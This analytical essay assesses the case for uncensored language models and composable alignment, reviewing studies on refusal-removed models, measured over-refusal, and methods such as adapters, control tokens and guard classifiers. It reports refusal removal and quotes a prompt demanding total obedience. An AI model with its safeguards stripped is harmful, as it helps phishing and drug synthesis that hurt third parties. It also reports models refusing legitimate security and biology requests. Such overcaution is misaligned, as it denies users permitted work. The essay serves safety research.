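The best evidence on what uncensored models do comes from Sokhansanj, who searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories (each the page and files for one model) belonging to 1,303 accounts. The total overstates the number of distinct uncensored models, because many are repackaged copies of other people's and because "roleplay" was one of the search words. Together they had about 43 million recorded downloads, not many more than the 38 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, a popular ordinary model. More than half contained files in a format designed for home computers. He found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that rents out access to models.

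He couldn't test them all, so he used a script to pick 20 that would run on a good home computer, favouring larger and more recent ones from a range of model families. He compared these with 5 original models that still had their developers' safety training. Two of the 20 were versions of WizardLM-Uncensored, and none was a Dolphin model. Fifteen had "abliterated" in their names, the usual word for models whose makers edited the refusals out of the finished weights, so the study is mostly about a later technique than Hartford's.

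DeepSeek's R1 model drafted a set of unsafe requests, and Sokhansanj edited them into a final 50. GPT-5 then judged each answer. Sokhansanj also judged 300 of the answers himself, and his judgment of whether the model had complied matched GPT-5's 99.7 percent of the time.

The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and the originals with 19.2 percent. Sokhansanj counted partial compliance as compliance and everything else, including error messages and gibberish, as refusal. About 3 percent of the modified models' replies were errors or gibberish, and none of the originals' were. Leaving those replies out raises the modified models' figure to about 83 percent, so counting them as refusals makes little difference. The comparison is loose because the two groups aren't matched pairs. WizardLM, for example, appears only in its uncensored form. Among the five originals,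 a small DeepSeek model complied with 39 percent of the requests, and the other four with 18 percent or less.

In January 2026 the same journal published a two-page item, Sokhansanj (2026), about *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Drexel's library lists the item as an "Annotation" and doesn't record whether it changes any of the paper's results. The figures here are from the original October 2025 article.

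The choice of requests matters more for premise 1 than the average does. Sokhansanj wrote them to reflect the law in different places, and nearly half concern Chinese rules. One asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another asks how to organise an unauthorised strike in Shenzhen. These count as unsafe, as do requests for a phishing script aimed at elderly people and step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine. Most people outside China would want a model to write the poem about Taiwan, and that is Hartford's case for getting rid of other people's rules. But removing refusals doesn't distinguish the poem from the phishing script, and compliance with the general requests for harmful instructions rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent.

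The refusals that remain aren't spread evenly across topics either. The modified models complied least with requests for biased content, such as a loan policy that disadvantages immigrants. Sokhansanj thinks people who remove refusals may not care much about that category. Another possibility is that models often argue with bigoted requests instead of declining them, and tools that look for refusals miss those responses.

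The country a model came from also seems to affect which requests it complies with after modification. Modified models built on Mistral, Llama or WizardLM complied more with requests that break Chinese rules than with those that break European ones. The modified DeepSeek models did the reverse, complying with 80 percent of the requests that break European rules and 74 percent of those that break Chinese ones. The sample includes only two modified DeepSeek models, so the 6-point difference could easily be chance. Still, if Sokhansanj is right that the original safety training explains the pattern, removing refusals leaves a weakened version of one developer's rules.

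### Is always complying a value?

Even if a future technique removed every refusal and every leaning, the model would still obey requests, and obedience is arguably a value too. A model that always complies puts its user's wishes ahead of everyone else's interests, including those of a pensioner who receives a phishing email it wrote. People who put their employer's wishes first in this way have a definite and rather unattractive moral outlook.

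In the system prompt for Dolphin 2.5, Hartford explicitly told the model to comply whether or not it agreed with the ethics or legality of a request, and described it as "completely compliant and obligated to the user's request". He wouldn't have needed to demand obedience if it were simply what remains when a model's values are removed.

Defenders can answer that a model that obeys is only deferring to its deployer. A word processor will produce a Catholic pamphlet or a leaflet about contraception, and nobody thinks it has views on either. Likewise, a model that does what its deployer asks has no opinion about the subject, only a rule about who decides. Every deployer gets the same treatment, whatever their religion or party, and none has to work around another's beliefs. On this view, the charge that obedience is a value uses "value" in two senses, because a rule about whose values to follow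 is different from a view on abortion or elections.

The answer shows that a compliant model can be neutral between deployers, which is the kind of neutrality Hartford's first reason requires, but not that it is neutral between a deployer and the people the deployer affects. Those people have no say in the rules, and a tool with no view about them serves the interests of whoever uses it. The defenders would have to reply that the law protects the people affected, which makes the model's neutrality depend on premise 6.

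There is also some evidence that training a model to comply changes more than its willingness to answer. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports problems with models trained this way, but finds that they aren't inevitable. Training on made-up documents reduced them, as did adding questions about the model's character to the training. Defenders of composable alignment can therefore still claim that a purely deferential model is possible, but its maker may have to think about its character and train for it, not just remove values.

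The word "deference" also leaves unclear whom the model should defer to. Hartford's argument requires a model that follows the deployer, so that a Catholic charity's rules hold when a visitor to its website wants to break them. The Dolphin 2.5 prompt instructs the model to obey the user. The difference doesn't matter when somebody runs a model at home, because the deployer and the user are the same person. On a public website they are different people, and following the deployer will sometimes mean refusing the user. Composable alignment therefore needs a model that won't refuse on its own account but will refuse when its deployer has told it to. Deleting refusals from the training data helps stop the model from refusing on its own account, but it also removes the model's examples of refusing on a deployer's instructions.

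## Must a deployer start from a model without refusals?

Hartford wrote that anyone building a composable alignment "must" begin with an unaligned instruct model. Whether that is true depends on the deployer, because some want a model to refuse more than it already does and others want it to refuse less.

A company that makes a tutor for ten-year-olds can download an ordinary instruct model, write a system prompt that rules out weapons, romance and finished essays, and add a guard classifier to catch what gets through. The model's own refusals rarely conflict with these restrictions, and the company would have wanted many of them anyway. Methods such as MOSAIC can also add restrictions to models that already refuse some requests.

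If a model refuses to write a stabbing scene for a crime novelist, adding a guard classifier won't help, because it can only block answers the model gives. Application code has the same limitation. The deployer can still try a system prompt, which the model may not follow, or change the weights through an adapter or further training.

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) suggests that refusals already in the starting model limit what a deployer can switch off. A deployer choosing from eight safety policies has 256 possible combinations, too many to train a model for each, so Pathmanathan and Huang trained a second network that takes the chosen policies and produces a matching adapter. On a 7-billion-weight model derived from DeepSeek's R1, turning on every policy raised the share of safe answers from 80.0 to 97.6 percent. Turning a policy off made the model reason about it less,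 and answers became less safe in some categories but hardly changed for violence. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the violence result to the starting model, which had already learned to refuse violent requests. Their training data for a switched-off policy came from that same model, so turning a policy off could at best restore the model's original behaviour, including its refusals.

### How often do refusals get in the way?

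Premise 2 is that refusals in the weights block some lawful uses. In everyday use they don't block many. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Beam refused 2.3 percent, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7 percent and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 4.3 percent. WildChat's compilers had removed toxic prompts, but some of the remaining prompts may still deserve a refusal, so the over-refusal rates are probably lower.

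Some occupations fare much worse than average, including biologists. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of the time on questions classed as benign, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 percent. The benign set has only 12 questions, each asked five times, so the percentages are imprecise, but a biologist using Opus 4.7 would clearly have had trouble.

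Hartford's remedy can't help that biologist directly, since nobody outside Anthropic can change Claude's weights. Among downloadable models, however, Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6 percent of the time on the full RefusalBench set, which includes the riskier questions, and DeepSeek R1 never refused. Both refused about a third of the time under one alternative framing, so the low rates aren't stable. *BioTIER* (2026), which covers 52 models and biological risks, also found that no open-weight model came close to the best closed ones at refusing. A biology lab that is tired of refusals may therefore need only an existing open instruct model.

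The security team's case is harder. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them, counting evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, and none about reading logs. Defenders have to ask about exploits and payloads, and those questions look much like an attacker's.

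Telling the model that the work is authorised may not prevent refusals. In this study, models refused 21.8 percent of requests that said so and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned authorisation mostly in their most sensitive requests, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the rate fell to 13.7 percent when Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to remove the claim. They suspect that models have learned to refuse more often after such claims because attackers make them too. They also warn that a system prompt declaring the model an authorised security agent could have the same effect, though the claims they studied were in the students' own messages.

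All three models in the study date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B, the only one that a team could download, 6.6 percent. Switching from Claude to Llama would have eliminated about two-thirds of the refusals, but roughly one request in fifteen would still have failed. An automated agent running overnight may not be able to rephrase a refused request as a student can.

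Premise 2 is true, then, and matters far more to some lawful users than to others. But much of the evidence for it comes from closed models, which a deployer can't modify the way Hartford proposes.

### The alignment tax, and an adapter that mostly avoids it

Safety training can also make a model worse at other things, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. If the loss is large, a deployer who starts from a model with refusals gives up some ability in exchange for rules the deployer may not want.

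Estimates of how much ability a model loses to safety training vary with the method. Bianchi and colleagues saw little loss from training on a few hundred safety examples. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model lost about 10 percent on two tests of general ability after ordinary safety training. Removing refusals doesn't necessarily restore ability. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and following instructions, went from 9.03 to 8.98 after fine-tuning removed its refusals.

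Krishna and colleagues at Apple wanted to keep safety training separate from the rest of the model, and their design is close to what Hartford described in 2023.

1. The conversation goes through the base model as usual. At each step the base model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit.
2. A small adapter runs alongside. It reads the base model's internal values and produces its own logits for the same tokens. The base model's weights don't change.
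3. The system mixes the two sets of logits, using a weight λ between 0 and 1, and converts the result into probabilities with a function called softmax:

   softmax( λ · z_base + (1 − λ) · z_adapter )

4. It picks the next token from those probabilities and starts again.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and only two tokens could start the reply, "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model scores them 4 and 1, and the adapter scores them 0 and 5. With λ at 1, only the base model's scores count, and "Sure" gets a probability of 95 percent. With λ at 0, only the adapter's count, and "Sorry" gets more than 99 percent. At 0.5, the mixed scores are 2 and 3, and "Sorry" gets 73 percent. The deployer can change λ at any time without retraining.

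On its own, the small adapter at its best setting kept 91 percent of the MT-Bench score but cut the score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, by only 45 percent. Krishna and colleagues therefore added a classifier, which also reads the base model's internal activations and predicts whether a request is unsafe. If it predicts the request is safe, λ is 1 and the user gets the base model unchanged. Otherwise the system lowers λ, to 0 in the strictest setting. They also tried a larger adapter, made by copying the base model's last two layers and training the copies.

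| Version | MT-Bench (higher is better) | MMLU, a knowledge test (higher is better) | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | Safe answers on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, the base model | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Ordinary safety training with LoRA | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66% |
| Copied-layers adapter plus classifier | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55% |
| Small adapter plus classifier | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74% |

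Krishna and colleagues describe the last row as a 93 percent improvement in safety on StrongREJECT, with 98 percent of the MT-Bench score kept. Ordinary LoRA training gave the same safety improvement but kept only 90 percent of the MT-Bench score, which is the basis for the claimed 8-point cut in the alignment tax. On MMLU the cut is 5 points. Much of the gain presumably comes from the classifier, which keeps the safety adapter off for harmless requests. The comparison doesn't include LoRA with the same classifier, which might have done nearly as well.

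For premise 4, the choice of base model matters more than the scores. Krishna and colleagues picked Zephyr because it had no explicit safety training that could blur the effect of their adapter. That doesn't mean the method needs such a model. Their classifier worked well by itself on ordinary instruct versions of Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, so a model's existing refusals are no obstacle to detecting harm. They didn't test the adapter, which changes the answers, on a model with safety training.

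Setting λ to 1 gives the base model's behaviour, so the formula suggests that if the base model won't write a murder scene, the system won't either at that setting. With a permissive base model, the deployer can choose anything between permissive and strict. Someone could instead train an adapter to be more permissive than its base, but that is another way of removing the refusals. This design supports Hartford's fourth reason more than any other discussed here.

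### One model that follows the deployer's rules

Another way to give deployers control is to teach a single model to follow whatever safety rules appear in its system prompt. This was the main aim of Zhang and colleagues, and their examples are much like Hartford's. A games studio allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs, a publisher serving Arab and Islamic countries wants no alcohol in its stories, and a public prosecutor needs to discuss why an attacker chose particular victims.

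Writing the rules in the prompt wasn't enough to lift refusals. The prompt gave the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B the prosecutor's rules and five examples, then asked why all the victims might be male students of colour. The model declined on the grounds that the answer could be used to discriminate against a group.

So they trained the model to follow such rules. They took about 40,000 requests, many of them risky, and sorted the risks into eight categories. They generated sets of rules, each allowing some categories and forbidding the others, and paired every request with four sets, so that the same request could be allowed under one and forbidden under another. For each pair they collected several answers and gave each a penalty. The penalty was small for containing a risk the rules allowed, larger for not answering, and largest for containing a forbidden risk. They then trained the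 model to prefer answers with low penalties.

Each answer received a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, which was made negative if the answer broke the rules. A refusal scored 0. The table gives the average score for versions of Llama 3.1 8B under the kinds of rules covered in training.

| Starting model | Method | Average score | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
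| Meta's instruct version | Rules in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained on example answers only | Rules in the prompt | 0.165 | 38.3% | 17.9% |
| Instruct version with safety removed | Rules in the prompt | −0.094 | 15.8% | 34.3% |
| Meta's instruct version | Trained to follow rules | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Trained on example answers only | Trained to follow rules | 0.352 | 47.6% | 6.0% |

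Of the two models on which Zhang and colleagues tried this training, the better starting point was the instruct version, which has Meta's refusals in its weights. If premise 4 were right, it should have been the worst. The comparison isn't clean, because Meta's version also had a lot of other training that the second model lacked, and they didn't try the full method on the model with its safety removed. With prompting alone, that model broke the rules in about a third of its answers. Zhang and colleagues removed the safety by further fine-tuning, so a model made by Hartford's filtering might do better, but for the children's tutor this result counts against starting without refusals. The training reduced ability only slightly, lowering the average over four general tests from 75.2 to 74.3.

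Some of the training answers did come from a model without refusals, the version of GPT-4o whose refusals Zhang and colleagues had removed. They were needed because a model can't learn to write a permitted murder scene without examples. Later, *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) got its examples without using such a model. It started from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary instruct model, which wrote all its own example answers, including the compliant ones. Qwen3-8B is fairly lax, though, and gave safe answers to only 31 percent of the requests in one test of disguised harmful prompts. The same group's earlier *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) used a control token to switch the whole model between modes. The newer model, called PACT, lets the deployer name kinds of risky request in the prompt and say for each whether to comply,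 redirect the user or refuse.

Si and colleagues also tested gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. They used a set of realistic scenarios from Zhang's group, which includes the games studio, and scored answers on the same scale. On requests that the rules allowed, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.974 and PACT scored 0.959. This suggests that an ordinary released model with refusals can follow a fair number of permissions, at least for mild requests. Si and colleagues' own test uses risk categories that PACT's training hadn't covered. When the deployer had given permission, PACT scored 0.885 on this test and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.486. However, the test favours PACT, because the team's in-house model wrote requests for both the training and the test.

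Hartford would dislike PACT's fixed limits, which are in the model's weights and which the deployer can't override. Few novelists would mind the limits on child abuse, terrorism and biological weapons. But in the example Si and colleagues give, a user requests a speech that calls a cultural taboo "primitive" to justify colonial exploitation, and the model writes a lecture on historical justice instead. A novelist whose villain is a colonial governor needs that speech, and no system prompt will get it. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between fixed and adjustable rules has grey zones. A model with a short list of fixed limits would serve the novelist as well as one with none, but the novelist doesn't choose what goes on the list.

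Retraining a model for new rules may also get cheaper. It usually requires new human judgments, but Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built a reward model that takes a written policy as input and scores answers against it. They report that models trained with it balance helpfulness and safety better than existing methods do. A security firm could in principle write its own policy and train an ordinary instruct model to follow it.

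### What a fresh start costs

A deployer can also go back to the pretrained model and do its own instruction training, as Hartford did. Hartford estimates in his guide that training the smallest WizardLM-Uncensored, with 7 billion weights, takes "maybe 26 hours" on a rented machine with four Nvidia A100 GPUs. A100s have commonly rented for between $1 and $4 an hour each, so the run's 104 GPU-hours would cost roughly $100 to $400.

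The Catholic charity could spend the same money training on data that includes its own rules. If examples of those rules made up about 3 percent of the data, as in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, the charity would add about 1,650 rows to Hartford's 55,000 and about 3 GPU-hours to the run. Starting from his finished model would take only those 3 GPU-hours, so the shared model saves the charity about 100 GPU-hours, or at most about $400. On either route, someone must write or check the 1,650 examples. At five minutes each, that takes about 137 hours, which costs far more than the computing.

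The adapter design takes more compute to set up than Hartford's whole run. The times Krishna and colleagues give for preparing the small adapter and the classifier add up to two and a half to three days on eight A100s, or 480 to 576 GPU-hours. Safety training then takes another 15 to 25 hours. The preparation doesn't depend on the rules, though, so a publisher could do it once for each base model and let deployers share the result.

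The same run costs more on a larger model. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-weight model would take about 1,040 GPU-hours and cost $1,000 to $4,200. A 405-billion-weight model, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, would take about 6,000 GPU-hours and cost $6,000 to $24,000. A model that size doesn't fit on a single ordinary machine, so the charity would also need engineers who can spread the training over several, and few charities would do that to change a handful of refusals.

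A deployer who starts again from a pretrained model loses training as well as money. Hartford gave his model 2023-style training on ChatGPT's answers, while a current instruct model has had much longer training in reasoning, coding and using tools, which a single cheap run can't reproduce. Some developers don't publish a pretrained version, as with gpt-oss, so nobody outside the company can start from one. A shared copy without refusals could save a great deal for a security team that needs a large, capable model and can't get it to act on permission given in the prompt. The children's tutor company gains nothing from that copy, and would have to put back refusals that the ordinary model already had.

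## How well do rules added afterwards work?

Premise 3 of Hartford's argument is that a deployer can add rules later to a model that has none. Anyone can type a rule into a system prompt, but the system may not always follow it. Measuring how well it does takes two numbers, the share of forbidden requests it refuses and the over-refusal rate, which here means the share of allowed requests it refuses. The second is needed because a chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly on the first but be useless.

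In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both numbers for several kinds of layer on the same requests. They picked five subjects that a service might keep from children (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex) and had a language model write requests about them. After filtering, they had 500 requests per subject, all of which ordinary aligned models answer by default, and 500 requests about other things. They kept a fifth of the 3,000 for testing. Then they switched on one to four rules at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer was a refusal.

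The first table gives the percentage of forbidden requests that the model refused, which should be high.

| Layer | One rule | Two rules | Three rules | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in the prompt | 76.7 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 44.5 |
| Adapter trained on better and worse answers (ORPO) | 79.8 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 76.4 |
| Adapter trained on example answers | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| MOSAIC, two trained vectors per rule | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
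| MOSAIC, five trained vectors per rule | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The second gives the percentage of allowed requests that it refused, which should be low.

| Layer | One rule | Two rules | Three rules | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in the prompt | 10.2 | 13.6 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| Adapter trained on better and worse answers (ORPO) | 29.1 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| Adapter trained on example answers | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
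| MOSAIC, two trained vectors per rule | 7.1 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| MOSAIC, five trained vectors per rule | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

### Rules in a system prompt

A system prompt needs no training, and the deployer can change it in a minute, but it takes up space in the context window. GPT-5 wrote the summaries of the forbidden subjects for this test, and each was roughly 100 tokens long, judging by the overhead that Peng and colleagues give. The prompt also made the model slightly worse at other things, lowering its score on the knowledge test MMLU from 55.2 to 52.7 with three rules in force.

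With one rule the model refused about three forbidden requests in four, and with four rules it refused fewer than half. Adding rules made the model worse at following the ones it already had. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and a better prompt than GPT-5's summaries might improve the results, but larger models show the same decline. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, took the prompt of a real adventure-game chatbot and added up to 20 simple rules, each requiring the model to print certain words under certain conditions. As they added rules, the pass rates of GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and the other models they tried fell towards zero, even though none of the test messages contradicted the rules or tried to trick the model. Newer models can probably follow more rules, but the real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected from public chatbots contained 5.1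 rules on average.

The weakness arises because no code enforces a system prompt. An operating system has code that checks whether a user may open a file, but a language model has only learned from training examples to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it. Some models learn this better than others. In one of Mu and colleagues' tests, the system prompt limited the model to writing sales emails, and the user asked for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. GPT-4o declined and explained its purpose, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

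Giving the model documents to read weakens the prompt further. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models that could retrieve outside text refused fewer harmful requests. On some tests of bias, they refused less often than copies whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Adding a safety prompt raised refusals only moderately. If a charity connects its chatbot to its own library of leaflets, the rules in its prompt might therefore work less well than they did in testing.

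### A fine-tuned adapter

With an adapter, the rule no longer depends on the model attending to a piece of text. The adapter trained on example answers refused 98.9 percent of forbidden requests with four rules in force, and it changed the model's MMLU score by less than one point. Making an adapter requires a training run and a set of examples, though not a huge one. Peng and colleagues used 1,800 distinct requests.

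How well an adapter works depends heavily on how it is trained. Peng and colleagues also trained an adapter of the same size with ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This adapter failed to refuse about a quarter of the forbidden requests and refused nearly 30 percent of the allowed ones. A deployer that saw only those results would conclude that adapters are hardly worth using.

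Even the good adapter refused about 6 percent of allowed requests. The Disentangled Safety Adapters design reduces this kind of error by switching the adapter on only when a classifier flags the request as unsafe.

Adapters are popular partly because people can download them separately and load several at once, but *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) found that adapters that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. A deployer that uses more than one has to test the exact combination it will run.

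### Learned control tokens

MOSAIC, Peng and colleagues' own method, falls somewhere between a prompt and an adapter. Before processing text, a model converts each token into a vector, normally by looking it up in a fixed table. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. Peng and colleagues kept the model's weights frozen and trained a few new vectors for each rule, which don't correspond to any word, and placed them before the user's request. Five vectors come to 20,480 numbers per rule, compared with 33.6 million in the adapter. To turn a rule off, the deployer leaves out its vectors.

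Training goes like this:

1. Choose a combination of rules and put their vectors in front of a request. Five rules can combine in 31 ways, and the count roughly doubles with each further rule. Peng and colleagues therefore fixed the amount of training data for each *number* of active rules and divided it among the combinations of that size.
2. If the request breaks one of the active rules, adjust the vectors to make a stock refusal more likely.
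3. If it doesn't, adjust the vectors so that the model answers as it would have done without them.

Step 3 is what keeps over-refusal down. Besides training on an ordinary good answer, it adds a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions with the vectors (p_ctrl) and without them (p_base). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all possible next tokens:

KL = Σ p_base · ln( p_base / p_ctrl )

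Suppose a child asks for a pancake recipe, and only two tokens could start the reply. Without the vectors, "Sure" has a probability of 90 percent and "Sorry" 10 percent. If the vectors leave those probabilities alone, the penalty is zero. If they make the two equally likely, it is 0.37, and if they reverse them, it is 1.76. This penalty gives the model feedback, token by token, on how far the rule has disturbed an unrelated answer, while an ordinary refusal example only teaches it how to handle similar requests.

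This layer gave the best results of any tested. With five vectors per rule and four rules active, the model refused every forbidden request in the test and 1.8 percent of the allowed ones, and its MMLU score stayed within 0.1 points of the original.

When Peng and colleagues trained each rule's vectors separately and then combined them, correct refusals fell to around 50 percent with two rules and 33 percent with three, roughly what one would expect if only one rule worked at a time. They think that one rule's vectors dominate and suppress the others. When rules do work together, it is because the training covered them in combination. A Catholic charity therefore couldn't take an alcohol rule from one publisher and a betting rule from another and expect both to hold.

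A single publisher can add rules to its own set, however. Peng and colleagues started with vectors for two rules, kept them fixed, and trained new vectors for one or two more. Correct refusals stayed above 99 percent and over-refusal between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. This is promising for Hartford's purposes, since the publisher could release a library of rules with the model and let each deployer choose. Deployers would have to run the model themselves, because services that rent out models generally don't let customers insert vectors.

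### What the percentages mean for a service

A service for children might receive 10,000 requests a day, of which 200 break one of its four rules. The figures for four rules would then give these results.

| Layer | Forbidden requests answered (of 200) | Allowed requests refused (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | about 111 | about 1,360 |
| Adapter trained on example answers | about 2 | about 600 |
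| MOSAIC, five vectors per rule | about 0 | about 180 |

With the prompt, the service would answer more than half the forbidden requests and wrongly refuse well over a thousand children a day. The adapter would answer very few forbidden requests and halve the number of wrong refusals. But because allowed requests outnumber forbidden ones by 49 to 1, even a low over-refusal rate produces many mistakes. About three-quarters of the adapter's refusals would be wrong, as would nearly half of MOSAIC's.

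The calculation probably overstates the number of wrong refusals for every layer, because it assumes that the service's traffic resembles the test. Peng and colleagues measured over-refusal on subjects whose rules were switched off, such as requests for horror stories when the other four rules were on. Those requests are closer to the forbidden subjects than most homework questions are. The zero for MOSAIC is also imprecise, because the test had about 100 requests for each subject, and a layer that fails once in several hundred requests could easily make no mistakes on it.

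The test also didn't include anyone trying to get round the rules, as children do. If refused children reword the question and the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, the prompt lets about 80 percent of them through within two tries, while the adapter lets through about 2 percent.

Peng and colleagues also tested models that already had their developers' safety training, and chose requests that such models answer. They chose this setup because most companies add rules to models of that kind. The harder case for composable alignment is a model trained to refuse nothing.

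### A model that corrects the answer

The layers described so far act before or while the model writes. Another approach is to let the model write freely and repair the output afterwards. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at IBM, built a three-step system for this in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*.

1. The base model writes an answer.
2. A router, which is a small adapter on the same model, sorts the answer into one of seven classes. Six are kinds of harm: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and harm in general. The seventh is no harm.
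3. If the router finds no harm, the user gets the original answer. Otherwise a second adapter, trained for that one kind of harm, rewrites it.

Earlier systems used separate models to detect harms, often one for each harm. Each model had to process the whole conversation again, which takes longer as the conversation grows. Here the adapters switch on only after the conversation, so they can reuse the base model's processing of it. On a gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, the delay before the first word stayed constant over a five-turn conversation, but it rose with ordinary LoRA adapters.

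The router's F1 score, which combines how many harms it catches with how often its alarms are right, was above 80 percent on three public datasets. Even the version with 2 billion weights did about as well as a general model with 12 billion. The correct labels came from another classifier, Granite Guardian, so the score measures agreement with that classifier, including any mistakes it makes. The rewriting was less impressive. Two language models judged the rewritten answers against the originals, and the trained correctors did about as well as IBM's plain Granite models asked to correct the text. The design mainly gives a deployer speed and the ability to swap parts.

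Campbell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The system repairs one kind of harm per answer, so it would treat a reply that is both violent and bigoted for only one of the two. It needs the model's weights. The judges looked only at the harm in question, so a harmless reply that no longer answered the user could still win. The six harms are also general, so a publisher that wanted no alcohol in its stories would need to train a new corrector on pairs of bad and repaired stories and retrain the router to recognise the new class.

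This kind of layer suits a model without refusals, in principle. The harmful answers in the tests came from the datasets, so the correctors learned to repair bad text regardless of its source. But if the underlying model were Dolphin, the correctors would presumably have more to repair.

### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier also works independently of the model it protects. Meta's Llama Guard series is the best known. Running a guard takes memory for a second model and delays every message. *TRACE* (2026) lists the sizes of current guards, including 0.6 billion weights for the smallest Qwen3Guard, 12 billion for Llama Guard 4 and 20 billion for the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The last two are larger than the 8-billion-weight chatbots that many deployers would use them to protect.

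Composable alignment needs a guard that enforces the deployer's own rules. According to *TRACE*, Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard can't do this because they classify text under categories that their developers fixed. When the rules change, the accuracy of such a guard can fall to about chance. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test in which the rules vary, Llama Guard 4 was right 51 percent of the time. That test used images, so the figure for text may differ.

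Other guards accept a written policy along with the text to check. The most prominent is gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, which has had mixed results in independent tests. *CourtGuard* (2026) found that the accuracy of the 20-billion-weight version ranged from 57 to 98 percent across nine datasets. The ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size, prompted to act as a judge, was more accurate on five of the nine and tied on two. Even 98 percent accuracy would mean 200 wrong verdicts a day for the service with 10,000 requests, as many as the forbidden requests it receives.

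*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of deployer-written rules. (This group, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is not the one that trained Llama to follow rules in its prompt.) They had language models write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects from fraud to academic cheating, and three policies for each conversation. Human experts checked samples. The guard had to name every rule that the conversation broke.

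In the easiest version, a policy has about 16 rules, and the guard can judge each one separately. In the next, it has about 29, because some rules have exceptions and others apply only under certain conditions. The policy for the children's tutor might forbid talk of weapons, except in history lessons that don't explain how to build one, and require a helpline number if a child mentions being hurt. The hardest version states the policy in invented terms, so the guard can't rely on what it learned in training. The table shows how often each guard named exactly the right set of rules.

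| Guard | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An exact match is a strict standard. The conversations broke five to seven rules on average, and a guard that noticed four of them would still have blocked the conversation, which may be all the deployer wants. But the drop from 38.6 to 2.0 percent is too large to be explained by the strict standard. Scored rule by rule, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b misjudged 18 percent of the relevant rules when they were separate and 52 percent when they had exceptions.

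Checking one rule at a time, with its exceptions already sorted and attached, fixes most of that. But it takes about 29 checks per conversation, and someone has to sort the exceptions first. Zhang and colleagues found that even with separate rules, a common mistake was for guards to match a keyword but miss who had said it or that the speaker was rejecting the idea. A general model used as a guard may also refuse to judge a case. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9 percent of the cases, compared with 0.5 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

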